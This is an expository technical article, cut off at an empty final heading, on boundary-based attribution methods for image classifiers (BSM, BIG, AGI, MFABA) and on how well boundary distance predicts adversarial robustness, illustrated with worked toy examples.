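# Boundary-based attribution and robustness to small input perturbations

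## What are a decision boundary, its normal and an attribution?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "dog" and "cat". A boundary-based attribution explains one such decision. It starts from the nearest input at which the decision would change and gives each feature of the original input (each pixel, for a photograph) a number for how much that feature matters at that nearest point. Robustness researchers look for the same point because its distance from the original input is their usual measure of how small a disturbance can overturn the decision. Most of this work concerns neural networks that classify images, though the geometry applies to any classifier that computes scores.

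### Scores, margins and the boundary

A neural network classifier takes a list of d numbers, x, and computes one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Most networks then apply a softmax, a function that turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the prediction. Below, "score" means the number before the softmax, also called a logit.

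The predicted class depends on the differences between scores, as Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. Adding 7 to every score, for example, changes no prediction. The basic object is therefore the margin function m, the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. When the rival is the highest-scoring other class, the value of m at the input is the logit margin. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal, so the margin between those two classes is zero there.

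The gradient of m is the list of its slopes, one for each input feature. At a boundary point, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary because m stays at zero along the boundary and so has no slope in that direction. Dividing the gradient by its length gives the boundary normal n, a unit vector that points into the region of the predicted class. The quickest way out of that region is along −n.

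Since m is the difference of two scores, the normal comes from the difference of their gradients. The gradient of the winning score alone can point in a different direction. For example, suppose one classifier has scores 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and 0, and another has scores 3x₁ + 10x₂ and 6x₂ + 5. Both have the margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, so they make the same decision on every input, but the gradient of the first class's score is (3, 4) in the first classifier and (3, 10) in the second.

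### Distance, and the linear example

The boundary distance ρ(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision at x, and the nearest boundary point x′ is where that perturbation reaches the boundary. This definition does not use the true label, so a wrongly classified input also has a boundary distance.

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε on an image allows every pixel to change by up to ε at once.

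The linear example is the margin m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, with the rival's score fixed at zero. At the input (5, 0), the margin is 15 − 5 = 10. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, its length is 5, and the normal is (0.6, 0.8). A step of ℓ2 length r can lower m by at most 5r, so the shortest step that reaches zero has length ρ = 10/5 = 2. The nearest boundary point is (5, 0) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, −1.6).

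In ℓ∞, where each coordinate may move by up to ε, m can fall by at most 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The distance to the boundary is therefore ρ = 10/7, or about 1.43, and the nearest boundary point is about (3.57, −1.43). The perturbation now changes both coordinates by the same amount and no longer runs along the normal. Because both the distance and the nearest point depend on the norm, reporting either one without the norm is incomplete.

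*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general rule behind both calculations. For a linear margin, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is the margin's value divided by the ℓ2 length of its gradient, and the ℓ∞ distance is the value divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. The division is needed because multiplying all scores by 10 makes both the margin and its gradient ten times larger without moving the boundary.

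For a nonlinear network, the same quotient estimates the distance to the boundary, and this estimate is called the linearised distance. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, give the formula for many classes. For each class other than the predicted one, they divide the difference between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients, then take the smallest result. The nearest boundary may not be with the class that has the second-highest score, because the gap to a lower-scoring class may close faster as the input changes.

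### ReLU networks, and the two-boundary example

Many image networks are non-linear because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore on or off at a given input. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) describe the resulting geometry in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. All inputs that share one pattern of on and off units lie in a flat-sided region, a polytope, and inside it the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. Crossing a side of the region switches a unit on or off, which can make the gradient change abruptly. The decision boundary is made up of flat pieces, each with its own normal.

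The gradient at x therefore describes only the region that contains x. If the nearest piece of the boundary lies in another region, the gradient at x may be perpendicular to a different piece, or to the extension of a piece into a part of the space where there is no boundary.

The two-boundary example shows this in two dimensions. The margin is m(x) = min{0.5(2 − x₁), 4(1 − x₂)}, the input is (0, 0), and the rival's score is again zero. A ReLU network can compute this minimum exactly, since min{a, b} = a − ReLU(a − b). At the input the two terms are 1 and 4, so m = 1 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0). The decision changes at x₁ = 2 going right and at x₂ = 1 going up. So ρ = 1 in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the nearest boundary point is (0, 1), and the normal there is (0, −1), at a right angle to the gradient at the input.

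The linearised distance at the input is 1/0.5 = 2, twice the true value. The two terms are equal along a line that passes about 0.74 from the input, and the nearest boundary lies beyond that line, in the other linear region. Neither the value nor the gradient of m at (0, 0) depends on where that boundary is. (With three classes, and one rival behind each boundary, the calculation rival by rival would give 2 and 1, and the smaller figure would be correct. A single rival whose margin bends offers no such help.)

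DeepFool, a search algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, makes the same error here. It treats the classifier as linear, steps to the estimated boundary, and repeats until the decision changes. From (0, 0), its first step lands on (2, 0), and it stops just past that point with a perturbation slightly longer than 2. This perturbation changes the decision, but a shorter one exists. Any such search gives an upper bound on ρ, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that their method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

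### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

In trained networks, the boundary is often very close to the input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case perturbations. An input with adversarial examples close by has a small ρ.

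Networks are vulnerable to worst-case perturbations but tolerate a good deal of random noise, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field. In the linear case, this is because a random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to the normal, so random noise has to be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to move the margin as far.

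On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found adversarial perturbations for one network, GoogLeNet, that averaged 0.19% of the length of the image vector. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have, for typical inputs, adversarial examples at an ℓ2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is its dimension, and that a single gradient step usually finds one. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so the distance is about a quarter of one percent of ‖x‖, up to a constant. The boundary of a random linear classifier is also about this far away, because its margin is typically ‖x‖ times the size of one weight, the length of its gradient is √d times the size of one weight, and dividing the first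 by the second gives ‖x‖/√d. The theorem assumes random weights and smooth activations, so it does not cover trained networks or ReLUs, and its agreement with the GoogLeNet result is suggestive at best.

The standard remedy is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average loss L (a penalty for wrong or unsure answers) small on the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replace each training input by the worst version of it within a set limit:

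min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label and δ the perturbation. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent: take a small step that raises the loss, pull the result back inside the limit if it has left it, and repeat. The network then trains on the perturbed inputs with their correct labels.

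From here on, a robust model is one that has had this kind of training, intended to keep its decisions unchanged under small worst-case perturbations, and a standard model is one trained only on clean data. Robust models can still be fooled. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. Training against perturbations measured in one norm may not protect against those measured in another, and it usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat.

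### Attributions

An attribution assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The oldest one relevant here is the saliency map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) defines as the gradient of a class score with respect to the input. The paper motivates this definition with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the sizes of the weights rank the pixels by importance. Near a given image, any smooth score is approximately a weighted sum, with the gradient as its weights. The pixels with the largest gradients are those that need to change least to affect the score most, which is close to a statement about perturbations. In the linear example, the saliency map is (3, 4), exactly along the boundary normal. In the two-boundary example, it is (−0.5, 0), which gives zero to the feature that can overturn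 the decision with the smallest change.

Gradients also fail where a score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, though x is the only feature there is. Their answer, Integrated Gradients (IG), compares the input with a baseline b, a reference input such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x and multiplies by the difference:

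IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt.

For the flat function with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. IG is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in f. IG attributions always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

The attribution depends heavily on the baseline. In the linear example with baseline (0, 0), IG on m gives (15, 0). The second feature gets zero because its value equals the baseline's, even though the normal has a larger component along it than along the first. In the two-boundary example the input is also (0, 0), so the same baseline gives zero for both features. Sundararajan and colleagues derive IG from axioms, including completeness, but this doesn't settle the choice of method. The axioms leave the baseline open, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, adds that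 axiomatic derivations like this one each fix the class of attributions and the path in advance.

Another weakness of the plain gradient is that, in a ReLU network, it can fluctuate sharply between images that no person could tell apart, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed. Their method, *SmoothGrad*, adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the saliency maps of the noisy copies. They had no ground truth, so they judged the results by eye, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. On the two-boundary example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate puts about 23% of the copies in the other linear region, where the gradient is (0, −4). The average gradient is roughly (−0.39, −0.91), which points mostly towards the nearer boundary. A little noise would not have this effect, because the copies have to reach the other region.

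Wang and colleagues use the boundary point x′ in two attribution methods. Boundary-based Saliency Map (BSM) takes the gradient of the class score at x′, and Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) uses x′ as the baseline. An attacker tries to keep the distance to x′ short, adversarial training is meant to lengthen it, and a certified radius is a proven lower bound on this distance, ρ. The same point is therefore used both to explain the decision and to measure how fragile it is. What, if anything, can we infer about the fragility from the explanation, or the reverse?

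## How is an attribution computed from the nearest boundary?

Computing a boundary-based attribution requires a point where the decision changes and a rule that turns gradients into one number per feature. BSM and BIG search for the nearest such point, while two related methods, AGI and MFABA, use whichever point an attack reaches first. The choice of point can change the attribution more than the choice of rule.

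### BSM and BIG

For an input x with predicted class c, Wang and colleagues define the Boundary-based Saliency Map as

BSM(x) = ∇f_c(x′),

where f_c is the score of class c. In the linear example this equals the saliency map, (3, 4). In the two-boundary example BSM takes the gradient at (0, 1) and returns (0, −4), while the saliency map at the input is (−0.5, 0). The idea predates deep networks: Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Lee and colleagues, which derived the importance of features from gradients on the boundary.

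BSM describes only one flat piece of the boundary, and even a small network has many pieces close to any input. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer BIG, which puts x′ into the IG formula:

BIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f_c(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

The path is the straight line from x′ to x. In a ReLU network, the integral is the average of the gradients of the linear regions the line crosses, each weighted by the fraction of the line inside its region. Wang and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 points.

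In the linear example, x − x′ = (1.2, 1.6) and the gradient is (3, 4), so BIG gives (3.6, 6.4), which adds up to the whole margin of 10. IG from a zero baseline gives (15, 0), which adds up to 15 because the point (0, 0) lies past the boundary, where m = −5. BIG splits the credit in the ratio 9 to 16, the squares of the gradient's entries, because x − x′ is parallel to the gradient. If the nearest point is measured in ℓ∞, the displacement is the same in both coordinates and BIG gives about (4.29, 5.71), a ratio of 3 to 4. So BIG, unlike BSM, depends on the norm even when the boundary is a single straight line.

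In the two-boundary example, BIG averages the gradient along the line from the nearest boundary point x′ = (0, 1) to the input x = (0, 0). The gradient is (0, −4) on the quarter of the line next to the boundary and (−0.5, 0) on the rest, so the average is (−0.375, −1). Multiplying by x − x′ = (0, −1) gives (0, 1). BIG therefore gives a nonzero attribution only to feature 2, which gets zero in the saliency map. The multiplication sets the attribution to zero for every feature that has the same value at the input and at the nearest boundary point, whatever the gradients along the line.

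These calculations use the margin m, which equals f_c in both examples because the rival's score is zero. They differ whenever the rival's score is nonzero. The earlier classifier with scores 3x₁ + 10x₂ and 6x₂ + 5 has the same margin as the linear example, but using its class score gives (3, 10) for BSM and (3.6, 16) for BIG. Applying both methods to m gives the same attributions for both classifiers. It also makes the BIG attributions sum to exactly m(x), since m is zero at x′.

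Wang and colleagues state that BIG keeps every axiom that IG satisfies, including completeness and symmetry. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The claim holds for a fixed baseline x′, because BIG is then just IG. But BIG uses the nearest boundary point as its baseline, and that point can have different values for interchangeable features. An example is the function Wang and colleagues use to illustrate symmetry, min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 1), treated as a margin. In ℓ2 the nearest boundary points are (0, 1) and (1, 0), both at distance 1. BIG gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) respectively, depending on which point the search returns, while IG from (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5).

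### The search for the nearest boundary

Finding x′ exactly is the same problem as proving that no perturbation of a given size changes the decision. This problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm keeps its running time manageable as networks grow. Boundary-based attribution therefore uses adversarial attacks to approximate x′. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) likewise uses attacks to compute an upper bound on the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary.

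Wang and colleagues run three attacks and keep the adversarial example closest to the input. They first run projected gradient descent (PGD) inside a small ball around the input, enlarging the ball until the attack succeeds. They then run the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to change the class, and AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. All their networks are ResNet50s, and the distances below are average ℓ2 distances.

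| Data and training | PGD | PGD + CW | PGD + CW + AutoPGD | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.412 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, robust (ℓ2, 0.5) | 1.288 | 1.096 | 1.096 | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.549 | 0.548 | 0.548 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet, robust (ℓ2, 3.0) | 2.870 | 2.617 | 2.617 | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, robust (ℓ∞, 4/255) | 2.385 | 2.058 | 2.058 | 98.9% |
| ImageNet, robust (ℓ∞, 8/255) | 2.378 | 1.949 | 1.949 | 99.1% |

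On CIFAR-10, PGD alone ends, on average, more than three times as far from the standard model's inputs as CW does. Part of this gap comes from the settings, since the smallest ball had a radius of 0.2 and PGD does not minimize distance within the ball. AutoPGD improves none of the averages, but this is weak evidence that CW had already found the nearest point. Wang and colleagues ran AutoPGD with one large ball (radius 1.0 for the standard CIFAR-10 model), and it searches for a high loss inside the ball rather than a short perturbation.

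On ImageNet, the search fails for the standard model on 27.9% of images. In these cases, the pipeline returns the last point PGD visited, which is not on a decision boundary. BIG still computes an attribution from this point, and the attribution sums to the difference in score between the point and the input.

How much this matters depends on the shape of the boundary. In the linear example, a search limited to radius 1 stops at (4.4, −0.8), and BIG gives (1.8, 3.2), half the correct attribution for each feature. In the two-boundary example, an attack that starts at the input goes right, as DeepFool does. Limited to radius 0.9, it stops at (0.9, 0), and BIG gives (0.45, 0). With no limit, it reaches (2, 0), and BIG gives (1, 0), which assigns all the attribution to the wrong feature. Both this attribution and the correct one, (0, 1), add up to the margin of 1, so a completeness check can't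 detect that the search missed the nearest boundary. Random starting points help a little. If they are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1.1, about one in ten falls in the linear region where the gradient leads to the nearer boundary.

BIG is defined using the nearest boundary. For the standard ImageNet model, Wang and colleagues' attacks found a boundary crossing on 72.1% of images, and the attributions for those images come from the closest crossing found. The attributions for the remaining images don't come from a crossing. BIG's scores for locating objects don't seem to depend on closeness. With PGD alone, the points lay farther away, but the scores stayed the same for the standard model and rose slightly for the ℓ2-robust one.

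The search also accounts for most of the computation. On the standard ImageNet model, PGD may use seven balls of up to 100 steps each, or up to 700 gradient computations, before CW and AutoPGD start. The integral takes about 20.

### Adversarial Gradient Integration

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, use the attack's path instead of a straight line. They treat classification as distinguishing the true class from each false class. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and the gradient of the true class t is minus the sum of the gradients of the false classes. Explaining why the network predicted t then amounts to explaining why it did not predict each of the false classes.

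For one false class i, AGI starts at the input and repeatedly takes a step that raises the output f_i. It stops when the network predicts i or when it reaches a maximum number of steps, which Pan and colleagues set at 20. The attribution of feature j is

AGIⱼ = − Σ (∂f_t/∂xⱼ) × dⱼ, with d = ε · sign(∇f_i) and ε = 0.05,

where the sum runs over the steps. AGI repeats this for 20 randomly chosen false classes and adds the results. The attribution for a single class can be informative in its own right. For a photograph of a koala, the animal's body accounts for the discrimination against "toilet tissue", while part of the tree trunk also counts against "polecat". Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because polecats don't live in trees.

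The justification for the curved path is that steepest ascent in the input space traces the shortest path in feature space, which is a straight line. The features are the outputs of the network's penultimate layer, and they feed a final layer that is usually linear. In general, though, steepest ascent in the input space doesn't trace a straight line in feature space. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the features with respect to the input, and w the final layer's weights for class i. The gradient of that class's score with respect to the input is Jᵀw, so a small step along it moves the features along JJᵀw, which need not be parallel to w. Taking only the signs of the gradient bends the path further.

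Nor does AGI look for the nearest boundary. Pan and colleagues define a targeted adversarial example as the closest input that the network assigns to the target class, but their algorithm stops at the first such input it meets and never tries to shorten the perturbation. ImageNet has 999 false classes per image, so a random sample of 20 has only a 2% chance of including the class on the other side of the nearest boundary. The steps are also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.05 moves it about 19 in ℓ2, some 35 times the average distance that Wang and colleagues found for a standard ResNet50. (Signed steps are long in ℓ2 for their size in ℓ∞, so the comparison is somewhat harsh.)

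In the linear example, AGI takes signed steps to roughly (3.57, −1.43) and splits the credit 3 to 4, as BIG does in ℓ∞. In the two-boundary example, it moves right to x₁ = 2 and assigns all the credit to feature 1.

Pan and colleagues report that AGI takes about 15 seconds per image for Inception-v3 on a GTX 1080 graphics card, or less than a second if the 20 searches run in parallel. They claim it satisfies three axioms: completeness, Implementation Invariance (two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions) and Sensitivity (if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature gets a non-zero attribution). Completeness holds only approximately, because the steps are finite.

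Wang and colleagues object too broadly that AGI breaks symmetry, citing Sundararajan and colleagues' proof that only a straight path preserves it. In their example, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) through (1, 0) gives all the credit for min(x₁, x₂) to x₂. But the proof concerns paths fixed without regard to the function, and AGI's path follows the function's gradient. If a smooth function treats two features interchangeably and their values are equal, its slope is the same in both, so the path keeps their values equal. AGI can break symmetry where the gradient jumps, as it does for min along the diagonal.

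It is still disputed whether the path should be curved or straight. Pan and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line between the same endpoints and judged by eye that the heatmaps were sparser and less focused on the object. Wang and colleagues measured better localisation with PGD and a straight line than with AGI, but they also changed the endpoints from targeted adversarial examples to untargeted ones.

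### MFABA, which stops at the first crossing

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, drop both the target class and the search for a close boundary point. The name stands for More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution. Their method starts at the input x₀ and raises the loss L step by step until the predicted label changes at some point xₙ, or until it has taken 50 steps. The attribution of feature i is

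MFABAᵢ = Σⱼ ½ (∂L(xⱼ)/∂xᵢ + ∂L(xⱼ₊₁)/∂xᵢ) × (xⱼ₊₁,ᵢ − xⱼ,ᵢ),

where j runs over the steps of the attack. Zhu and colleagues derive this from a second-order Taylor expansion of the loss, in which they replace the costly second derivatives with the difference between the gradients at the two ends of each step. The result is the trapezoidal rule for integrating the gradient along the attack path. The attack needs most of those gradients anyway, so the attribution adds almost nothing to the cost. Zhu and colleagues put the typical number of steps at 3 to 10.

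The method has a "smooth" version, which steps by the sign of the gradient, and a "sharp" version, which steps along the gradient scaled to length 1. In the linear example, the smooth version splits the credit 3 to 4 and the sharp version splits it 9 to 16, the same splits as BIG in ℓ∞ and ℓ2, respectively. When there is only one flat boundary, the first crossing and the nearest crossing are practically the same.

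They differ in the two-boundary example. Both versions of MFABA move right to x₁ = 2 and assign all the attribution to feature 1. They follow increases in the loss, and moving up toward the nearest boundary doesn't increase the loss at first, because the margin stays at exactly 1 for the first three quarters of the way.

Zhu and colleagues consider this a strength. They call a point near the input "aggressive" if its loss is higher than the input's, and they argue that the other points on BIG's straight line distort the attribution. They support this by comparing heatmaps with and without those points. In the two-boundary example, the first three quarters of BIG's line are non-aggressive, but removing them wouldn't change BIG's attribution, because the margin falls only on the last quarter. Restricting a path to aggressive points can also rule out the shortest route to a different decision.

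Zhu and colleagues point out that a class's raw score can be a poor output to explain. Suppose an attack moves the scores of classes A, B and C from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6). The prediction changes from C to B, yet C's score rises, so BIG's attributions for that score would sum to a negative number. MFABA uses the softmax output, which falls in this case. But C's softmax probability can also rise when the prediction changes, as when the probabilities go from (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) to (0, 0.52, 0.48). C's margin over the class that replaces it always falls, so the margin is the safer choice.

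The argument that MFABA satisfies Sensitivity is incomplete. Zhu and colleagues argue that the attributions add up to L(xₙ) − L(x₀), so a change in the loss must produce non-zero attributions. This is enough on a straight path, where features that don't differ between the endpoints get zero. If only one feature differs, it must receive the whole sum. On a curved path, other features can change and return to their starting values, and still receive some or all of the attribution. In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that approximate completeness does not establish Sensitivity for their own attack-based method.

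The trapezoidal rule satisfies completeness more closely than using only the gradient at the start of each step. It reduces the error in the sum from 26% to 1.2% on CIFAR-10, from 10% to 4.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 2.1% to 1.2% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results for MFABA are identical to five decimal places (0.01165) despite different networks and data, so one of them may be a copying error.

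Zhu and colleagues compare attributions using insertion and deletion scores, as Pan and colleagues did. Insertion starts from a blank image, adds pixels in order of attribution and measures the area under the curve of the network's output, so a higher score is better. Deletion removes pixels from the original image in the same order, and a lower score is better. Each cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score.

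| Network | IG | BIG | AGI | MFABA (sharp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.322 / 0.045 | 0.484 / 0.056 | 0.463 / 0.059 | 0.541 / 0.063 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.147 / 0.030 | 0.291 / 0.049 | 0.370 / 0.038 | 0.324 / 0.057 |
| VGG16 | 0.097 / 0.025 | 0.227 / 0.039 | 0.291 / 0.032 | 0.286 / 0.041 |

MFABA has the best insertion score on one of the three networks, and AGI has the best on the other two. On deletion, MFABA is worst on all three, and IG is best or tied for best. Pan and colleagues caution that very small deletion scores are not very informative, because removing pixels can itself act as an adversarial perturbation. MFABA also leads on a third measure, which tracks accuracy as more of the image's information becomes visible, but by only 0.003 to 0.019. Calling MFABA "more faithful" is therefore generous. Scores are also hard to compare across papers. For plain saliency maps on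 Inception-v3, Pan and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.537, while Zhu and colleagues report 0.279.

The speed claim is better supported, but the size of the speed-up depends on the baseline. The abstract gives a speed-up of more than 101 times over "state-of-the-art" algorithms. That figure compares MFABA with BIG on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, where MFABA processed 137 images per second and BIG processed 1.35. MFABA is about 4 to 8 times faster than ordinary IG and 181 to more than 1,000 times faster than AGI. It is faster than BIG mostly because it doesn't search for a close boundary point, so the two methods solve different problems.

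### Later methods

Most work since MFABA still uses attack paths. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) extends AttEXplore and rewrites IG as an integral along the gradient path between an adversarial example and the input. AttEXplore randomly perturbs all the frequencies of an image before it takes gradients. Yavari and colleagues perturb low frequencies (overall shapes) and high frequencies (edges and textures) separately, with weights α and 1 − α. They average the gradient over several perturbed copies, take a step based on its sign, and sum the products of gradient and step, much as AGI does.

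On ImageNet, this raised the insertion score above AttEXplore's on four of five networks, by up to 15.4%. Choosing α for each image raised it on all five, by up to 24.4%. Yavari and colleagues also found that higher insertion scores did not consistently bring better localisation. Their method is further from a nearest-boundary attribution than MFABA because its weights scale the image as well as the noise. At α = 0.5, the perturbed copies have about half the original pixel values, so the gradients come from images far from the input.

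Morasso and colleagues propose Informed Baseline Search, which first samples points on the decision boundary, then uses a fixed criterion to pick one of them as the IG baseline for each input. They argue that a neutral baseline has to lie on the boundary because that is the only place where the network favours neither class. They tested the method only on synthetic data, and covering a boundary with samples gets much harder as the number of features grows.

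*FRInGe* (2026) compares a new method with ten others, including AGI, on six network architectures and finds that no method is best on every measure. BlurIG has the best average insertion and deletion scores in the comparison. It integrates gradients over progressively blurred copies of the image and uses no decision boundary.

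## How well does the distance to the nearest boundary predict local robustness?

An attack that searches for x′ also returns the distance from the input to x′, which researchers use to judge how fragile a decision is. The exact distance ρ(x) is worst-case robustness by definition, so no experiment could show it to be a poor measure. But experiments are needed to tell whether a quickly computed estimate of ρ(x) separates fragile inputs from robust ones, and the answer varies from network to network.

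### The exact distance

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a classifier ε-robust at an input x if no perturbation smaller than ε changes its decision. The boundary distance ρ(x) is the largest ε for which this holds. It therefore determines whether the classifier is ε-robust at x for any ε, as long as distance and perturbation size are measured in the same norm.

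The ranking of two inputs by robustness can reverse when the norm changes. The input in the linear example is 2 away from its boundary in ℓ2 and 1.43 away in ℓ∞. A second input, whose decision changes only when its first feature rises by 1.8, is 1.8 away from its boundary in both norms. It is therefore less robust than the first input in ℓ2 but more robust in ℓ∞.

Unlike robust accuracy, ρ(x) ignores the true label. Robust accuracy, the usual summary for a whole model, counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly and no perturbation within ε changes that.

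For large networks, the measured distances come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on ρ. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that any perturbation that changes the decision gives such a bound, even if the attack was aiming for a different class. These distances can only overestimate robustness, and they do so when every attack misses the nearest boundary.

### The linearised distance

The linearised distance needs no search at all, and a short argument gives its formula for every norm. Let g be the gradient of the margin m at x. If m were linear, a perturbation δ would change it by g·δ (the sum of the products of their entries), and reaching the boundary would require g·δ = −m(x). Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

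|g·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p × ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖_q is called the dual of ‖·‖_p. A perturbation that reaches the boundary must therefore have a size of at least m(x)/‖g‖_q. Some δ always attains equality, so this is the distance itself:

linearised distance = m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖_q.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute entries. These dual norms give the divisors 5 and 7 in the linear example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the same duality gives the direction of the best attack. In ℓ∞, every coordinate moves by the full ε, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient entry. Many tiny changes can then add up to more than the margin.

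Etmann and colleagues prove that the formula is exact for a piecewise linear network under two conditions. The linear region around x must extend at least as far as ρ(x) in every direction, and the formula must take the minimum over all rival classes. The two-boundary example fails the first condition because the region extends only 0.74 from the input while ρ is 1, so the formula gives 2. They acknowledge that real networks typically violate this condition too, so the formula is then an approximation.

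The linearised distance can be longer or shorter than ρ, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. In the two-boundary example, it is too long because the margin falls faster farther out. It is too short when the margin falls quickly at first and then slowly, as with m(x) = max{1 − 2x₁, 0.5 − 0.25x₁} at x₁ = 0. There the linearised distance is 0.5, but the margin doesn't reach zero until x₁ = 2. The length of a successful attack, by contrast, is an upper bound on ρ.

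Jakubovitz and Giryes show that the linearised ℓ2 distance is at least the logit margin divided by √2 times the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of every score with respect to every feature, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. This bound applies only to the linearised distance, so it can exceed the true distance. In the two-boundary example, the bound is 1/(√2 × 0.5), or about 1.41, which is below the linearised distance of 2 but above the true distance of 1.

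### Tests of the linearised distance

How far a real network departs from linearity depends partly on its training. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on MNIST handwritten digits, both at clean images and at the perturbed images that DeepFool found. In a standard network, the norm rose 34%, from 0.140 at the clean images to 0.188 at the perturbed ones. In an adversarially trained network, it rose just over 1%, from 0.141 to 0.143. If the gradient of the margin behaves like the whole Jacobian, the linearised distance should be noticeably too long in the standard network and about right in the adversarially trained one.

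Small gradients alone don't have this effect. Jakubovitz and Giryes also trained a network with a penalty on the Jacobian, which reduced the norm to 0.0315 at clean images, but the norm was 75% higher, at 0.055, at the perturbed images. This network has much flatter scores than the other two, but its gradient at the input predicts the gradient at the boundary less accurately.

Etmann and colleagues tested the linearised distance directly. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet at several settings, penalising the squared gradient of the loss in each case to make the networks more robust. For one model per dataset, they compared the linearised distance of 1,000 validation images with the distance that the CW attack found. They describe the correlation as high on both datasets and call the linearised distance an adequate approximation, even for the highly non-linear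 ImageNet network. They show this with scatter plots and give no coefficient in the text.

This evidence is encouraging but has two limits. First, the gradient penalty may have made these networks unusually easy to linearise, although the Jacobian figures above suggest that it doesn't necessarily do so. Second, the comparison can't reveal an error that both methods share. CW also follows gradients, so in the two-boundary example it can stop at distance 2, the same wrong answer that the linearised distance gives.

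The estimate isn't free, either. It needs a gradient for every class, so an ImageNet network requires 1,000 gradients per image.

### An error bound close to the boundary

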